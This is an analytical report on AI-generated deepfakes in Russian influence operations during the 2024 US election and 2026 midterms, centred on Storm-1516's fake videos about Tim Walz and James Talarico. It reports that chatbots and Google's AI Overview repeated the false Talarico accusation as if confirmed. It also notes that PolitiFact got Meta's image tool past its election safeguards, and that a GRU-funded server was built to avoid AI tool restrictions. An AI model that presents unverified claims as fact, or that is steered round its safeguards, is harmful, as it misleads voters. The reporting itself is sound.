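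Rybar, which MTAC renamed Volga Flood in September, used AI to produce more than its analysts, illustrators, map-makers and linguists could on their own. MTAC ranked it among the leading Russian users of AI for this purpose but did not say how much its output had grown.

According to the Treasury, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise used money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to build its own server for generative AI and maintain at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. The stories on these sites seemed to corroborate each other. This is the second stage of Storm-1516's method, so even a video with a human actor could depend on AI for its supporting evidence.

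Dougan's sites probably didn't make the Walz accusation popular. WIRED reported that more than 100 of them published a story about it simultaneously on the Saturday after the video appeared, when millions of people had already seen the video. A story about the claims also reached MSN, Microsoft's news aggregator.

A fake recording of Barack Obama challenges MTAC's finding more directly. It surfaced on one of Dougan's sites in August and seemed to implicate Democrats in the July attempt to assassinate Trump. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal listed it among "some of the most viral Russian disinformation targeting Harris", attributing that description to Microsoft and the monitoring company NewsGuard. MTAC did not discuss the recording in its August, September or October reports.

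### Independent evidence from 2024

Other researchers also found that AI had mattered less in the year's elections than people had feared, although few of them measured reach as MTAC had. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, such as satire and openly translated speeches. They estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to reproduce without AI, using actors or editing software.

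The database contains only what WIRED noticed, and because it covers only AI, it cannot show whether cheap fakes did better. The cost estimates also apply only to single items. Hiring an actor for one video is cheap, but paying people to fill 100 websites is not, and the Russian operators had turned to AI for that task. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that the database listed a video with a hired actor as an AI fake, the same confusion that arose over the Walz video.

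The News Literacy Project, an American educational non-profit, found that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. This count supports MTAC's view that AI was a small part of the problem, but it does not show that a typical cheap fake reached more people than a typical deepfake.

Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reported Meta's statement that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Fact-checkers see only some of what circulates, and Meta has an interest in the result because it makes AI tools.

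The US intelligence agencies took a similar view to MTAC's before the vote. In its 23 September update, ODNI wrote that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. ODNI published no data on reach, so its agreement lends MTAC's view authority but adds little evidence. It also said the future risk depended on whether foreign states could get around the restrictions in AI tools, develop sophisticated models of their own and aim the results at the right audience.

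Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the research after the election and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. They had been sceptical before the election, as had Kapoor and Narayanan, and the Knight Institute published pieces by both pairs. But Simon and Altay's case draws on much older research into political persuasion.

### Other explanations for the small effect

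One explanation from that research is that almost nothing persuades large numbers of voters in a general election. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choice of candidate at zero. Nine further experiments by the same researchers gave the same average. In another trial, showing advertisements to two million persuadable voters for eight months had only small effects on turnout. In a third study, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

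These were mostly tests of ordinary campaigning, and a shocking fake that people believe might work differently. If the results carry over, they apply to cheap fakes as much as to deepfakes. They would explain why neither kind swung the election, but not why one kind spread further. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution is more useful for explaining that difference. They argue that AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but does not supply an audience, and that people mostly accept and share what already suits their politics. The Walz video's sudden success fits this argument well.

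Public awareness may also have helped. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* calls it an effective defence, and after two years of warnings many voters were looking for deepfakes. Some X users dismissed the Walz video as a deepfake because of distortions around the man's mouth. The video was fake, but it may not have been a deepfake. Others compared the man in it with yearbook photographs of Metro, which was a more reliable test. The video still reached millions of people.

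A third possibility is that rules and safeguards worked. Tuquero reported that OpenAI had banned political campaigns from using its tools, and that OpenAI and Meta had each refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, thought that detection, public warnings and bans had all mattered. But PolitiFact got Meta's tool to make pictures that supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio. The GRU's support for a private AI server suggests that the restrictions were an obstacle, but that a state could pay to avoid them. If safeguards were the main reason, the finding reflects the tools that propagandists could use in 2024 more than voters' resistance to deepfakes.

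Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025) credited the Munich accord with contributing to the "limited impact" of deceptive AI content in the European Union's 2024 elections. But the evidence that companies kept their promises is weak, because the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, had to rely on the companies' own reports when it assessed their compliance. MTAC does not appear to have published its own assessment after the US vote, so its last known assessment of deepfakes in that election is the one from 23 October.

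## The 2026 midterms and the deepfake about James Talarico

The next US national elections were the midterms of 3 November 2026. Two weeks before the vote, Storm-1516 released videos, probably entirely AI-generated, of a supposed sexual assault victim. The videos passed 850,000 views in a day, far more than MTAC reported in 2024 for its best-documented AI fake of the US campaign. Nobody has shown that they changed any votes.

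### The accusation of 20 October

Texas opened early voting on 19 October. The next day, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos of a man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012. He said it happened at a San Antonio middle school where Talarico had taught the real Lewis.

The accusation was false. The real Lewis told a fact-checker the next day that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He called the video "very bad AI" and guessed that someone had used pictures and posts from his Facebook page.

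Whoever ran the account had prepared it in advance. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, an article in a partisan newsletter, reported that the account dated from September, that 15 bots shared the accusation at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it too. The figure of 850,000 views in 24 hours comes from Alethea, a threat intelligence company, which gave it to The New York Times, according to the activist outlet YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). X suspended the account, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. Views had passed 1.3 million by election day, according to Shalev's *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (2026).

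The 850,000 views can include repeat views by the same person and views added by bots, but some accounts treated them as 850,000 people.

### The evidence for Storm-1516 and for AI

On 21 October Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, assessed with high confidence that Storm-1516 had made the videos and said they were very likely deepfakes. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also named the group. Clemson's Darren Linvill found that accounts sharing the new material had previously shared Storm-1516's work, the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). This is better evidence of who spread the videos than of who made them, but the story was also almost the same as one the group had told about Tim Walz in 2024.

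Lead Stories ran both videos through a detection tool from the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated and classified the voice as synthetic. Fact-checker Ed Payne also noticed that the lips did not quite match the words and that the man's body and the background hardly moved.

Such scores deserve some caution, because Payne relied on similar tools in 2024 when he judged the Walz video to be AI-generated, and specialists including Hany Farid disagreed. But Farid told the Associated Press that AI had probably generated the Talarico video, so the case for calling it a deepfake is considerably stronger than it was for the Walz video.

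### Why the Walz video got more views

The Walz video had nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours, by MTAC's count. The Talarico videos got about a sixth as many, but this difference doesn't show that using AI reduced their audience.

Walz was running for vice-president, so every American voter had a reason to be curious about him, while Talarico was running only in Texas. The state has roughly 9% of the US population, so a sixth of the Walz video's views is a respectable number for a Texan story, although nobody has published how many of the viewers were Texans. X also limited the spread of the original posts by suspending the account. The Walz video spread widely only after a popular conspiracy account repackaged it, which had nothing to do with how the video was originally made.

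Bot views also complicate the comparison with the Walz video. Four days before the Talarico videos appeared, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of other fakes about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). If Storm-1516 did the same, its real audience was smaller than 850,000. The Walz figure may also include bot views, and without an estimate for either video, the true ratio could be higher or lower than a sixth.

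The comparison with the AI-voiced video of Kamala Harris from 2024 is less favorable to MTAC. That video drew tens of thousands of views, and the Talarico videos drew somewhere between 8 and 85 times as many. MTAC had also argued that fully synthetic video is less effective than real footage with a little AI added, but here the fully synthetic fake did much better.

MTAC had also said that unknown people are easier to fake than famous ones, which may explain why Storm-1516 faked the accuser, Lewis, instead of Talarico. Many Texans knew what Talarico looked and sounded like, but hardly any had seen Lewis. They had nothing to compare the man in the video with, so they could mistake stiff movements or a flat voice for nerves.

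In March 2026, Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an online ad against James Talarico in which an AI-generated version of him spoke to the camera for more than a minute. CNN's Daniel Dale presented it as an example of how far the technology had come. The ad falls outside MTAC's remit because an American party made it, but it shows that by 2026 an ordinary campaign could fake even a well-known face. MTAC had warned in April 2024 that better tools were coming.

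Using a real but obscure person is risky because he can deny the story, and Lewis did so publicly within a day. An invented pupil could not have contradicted it, but reporters would have found no trace of him at the school.

A second fake from the same weeks targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and used photographs of a former intern, along with an allegation she had never made. Farid found signs of AI in it but called it a "fairly low-tech fake". Linvill thought it probably came from Storm-1516 too. The Associated Press did not give a view count for the Brown video. A count would allow a fairer comparison between a crude fake and a deepfake, since both were about Senate candidates, appeared in the same month and probably came from the same group. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate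 candidates* (2026) counted three Senate Democrats among the group's targets.

### Chatbots that repeated the claim

The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard tested how AI products handled the story. When its analysts asked whether Talarico had faced an accusation of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, though the sources it cited did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published the day before the election.

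Brandt's explanation is a "data void", a gap that opens when people start asking about something before reliable sources have covered it. Lead Stories found the same gap on 21 October, when its searches of Google News and Yahoo News for the accusation returned nothing from an established outlet. A chatbot that searched the web that morning would have found the posts and very little to contradict them. It could still have answered honestly that an unverified account had made the accusation and no news organisation had confirmed it.

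Brandt argued that chatbots gave the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The claim about authority is more convincing than the claim about reach, because NewsGuard tested what the chatbots told a tester but didn't measure how many voters asked them. Someone who asks whether Talarico has been accused of abuse has probably heard the rumour already, so a chatbot is more likely to confirm the story for people who are checking it than to spread it to new people.

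That would still be useful to Storm-1516. The group normally builds fake news sites so that its stories seem to have a second source, and here two of the world's largest technology companies provided one. Brandt thought it was unclear whether the group had targeted the chatbots or had been lucky.

NewsGuard had already documented this weakness in March 2025, when it reported that the ten leading generative AI tools had repeated false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of pro-Kremlin sites. In August 2026 it tested seven Chinese chatbots and found that they failed to debunk China's false claims 53% of the time. Failing to debunk a claim is a looser standard than repeating it, but such chatbots can spread a government's version of events without a social media campaign.

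The episode was embarrassing for Microsoft because its chatbot had repeated a story from Storm-1516, a group that a Microsoft team has followed for years. Five weeks earlier, on 15 September, the company had published a post on helping voters find election information, in which it acknowledged that such information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". Microsoft and Google had both announced safeguards for the midterms that month. Neither replied to NewsGuard's questions.

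The episode also shows a limit in MTAC's method. Its 2024 comparison of deepfakes with simpler fakes relied mostly on views and shares, which could miss people misled by false answers from Google's and Microsoft's products. Nobody outside the two companies can count how often their products gave such answers.

### The celebrity clips and the return to AI

The Talarico videos came at the end of a longer Russian campaign. Starting in early September, clips on X seemed to show actors and musicians, including Julia Roberts, Robert De Niro and Cher, attacking the Democrats. Many carried the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

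Reports disagree about how much AI was used in the clips. Bloomberg called them AI-fabricated, and Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) used the word "deepfake". Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, counted 16 videos and said the operators had added cloned voices and a CNN logo to real footage, which would make the videos AI-enhanced. But Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described authentic footage of Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker with text laid over it, an edit that needs no AI. The reports may concern different clips. Even so, much of the material called "deepfake" in 2026 would have been put in another category by MTAC two years earlier.

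Graphika attributed the campaign with high confidence to Operation Overload and to an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Shalev called the network behind the clips Matryoshka. Operation Overload and Matryoshka are very probably both names for the group that MTAC calls Storm-1679, which is known for imitating news outlets. *Russia Churning Out Fake U.S. News* (2025) reports that in August 2025 NewsGuard found the group imitating ABC News, the BBC and Politico while it targeted elections in Germany and Moldova. In September 2026 Graphika found fake BBC, CNN and Politico videos beside the celebrity clips. If the group did adopt AI voices in between, it still kept imitating news outlets.

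The choice of targets had changed more clearly. In 2023 MTAC thought midterms were a poor target because they required so much local knowledge. Graphika listed nine Democratic politicians, in states from Alaska to Maine, whom the September videos accused of corruption, antisemitism or misconduct. The operators needed little local knowledge for this, since they could make the same kinds of accusation everywhere and change the name. Storm-1516 did something similar when it reused the Walz story, though it also found one of Talarico's former pupils.

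AI makes this kind of repetition cheaper. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that it was helping foreign operatives produce and spread deceptive messages for less money. That is a good reason to expect more fakes, including from groups whose fakes rarely succeed, but not necessarily better ones, as Watts pointed out in 2024.

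Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on 30 October, identified three sets of accounts, linked to the Chinese network Spamouflage, that posed as American voters and spread divisive political messages. The network had also posed as American voters before the 2024 election.

### What researchers knew after the vote

US intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia for the Walz material before the 2024 vote, but in 2026 the public attributions came mainly from companies and universities. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, said after a classified briefing on 21 October that Russia was targeting Democratic candidates. As of the night before the election, Shalev had found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. DiMolfetta's sources also described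 weaker cooperation among the federal government, the states and industry.

Microsoft was also quieter. MTAC does not appear to have published a report on the midterms, and Watts does not seem to have commented publicly on the Talarico videos. The Council of Europe's undated profile still lists him as general manager of MTAC. The team appears to have neither defended nor revised its 2024 finding in response to the new evidence.

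No published study appears to have measured whether the 2026 fakes changed anyone's vote. The Texas result alone could not show whether they did, because nobody can say how the race would have gone without the videos.

The most relevant research to appear since the election concerns a different target, Volodymyr Zelensky. In a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Linvill, his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren and others followed Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelensky through social media and into Google searches. Introducing an interview with Linvill and Warren in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) wrote that Russian operations now seldom try to change people's beliefs and usually aim to steer public conversation towards certain subjects.

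Searches are better evidence of attention than views, because a person has to care enough to type a question. They don't show belief, and some of the people searching will be sceptics looking for the debunking. But if a deepfake is meant to change what people talk about, it can succeed even when most people recognise it as fake. In that case, the lack of evidence that deepfakes persuade voters is less reassuring than it sounds.

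The Clemson research also makes the chatbot errors look more serious. When a story prompts people to search Google, many of them now see an AI-written summary, and on the morning of 21 October that summary repeated the lie.
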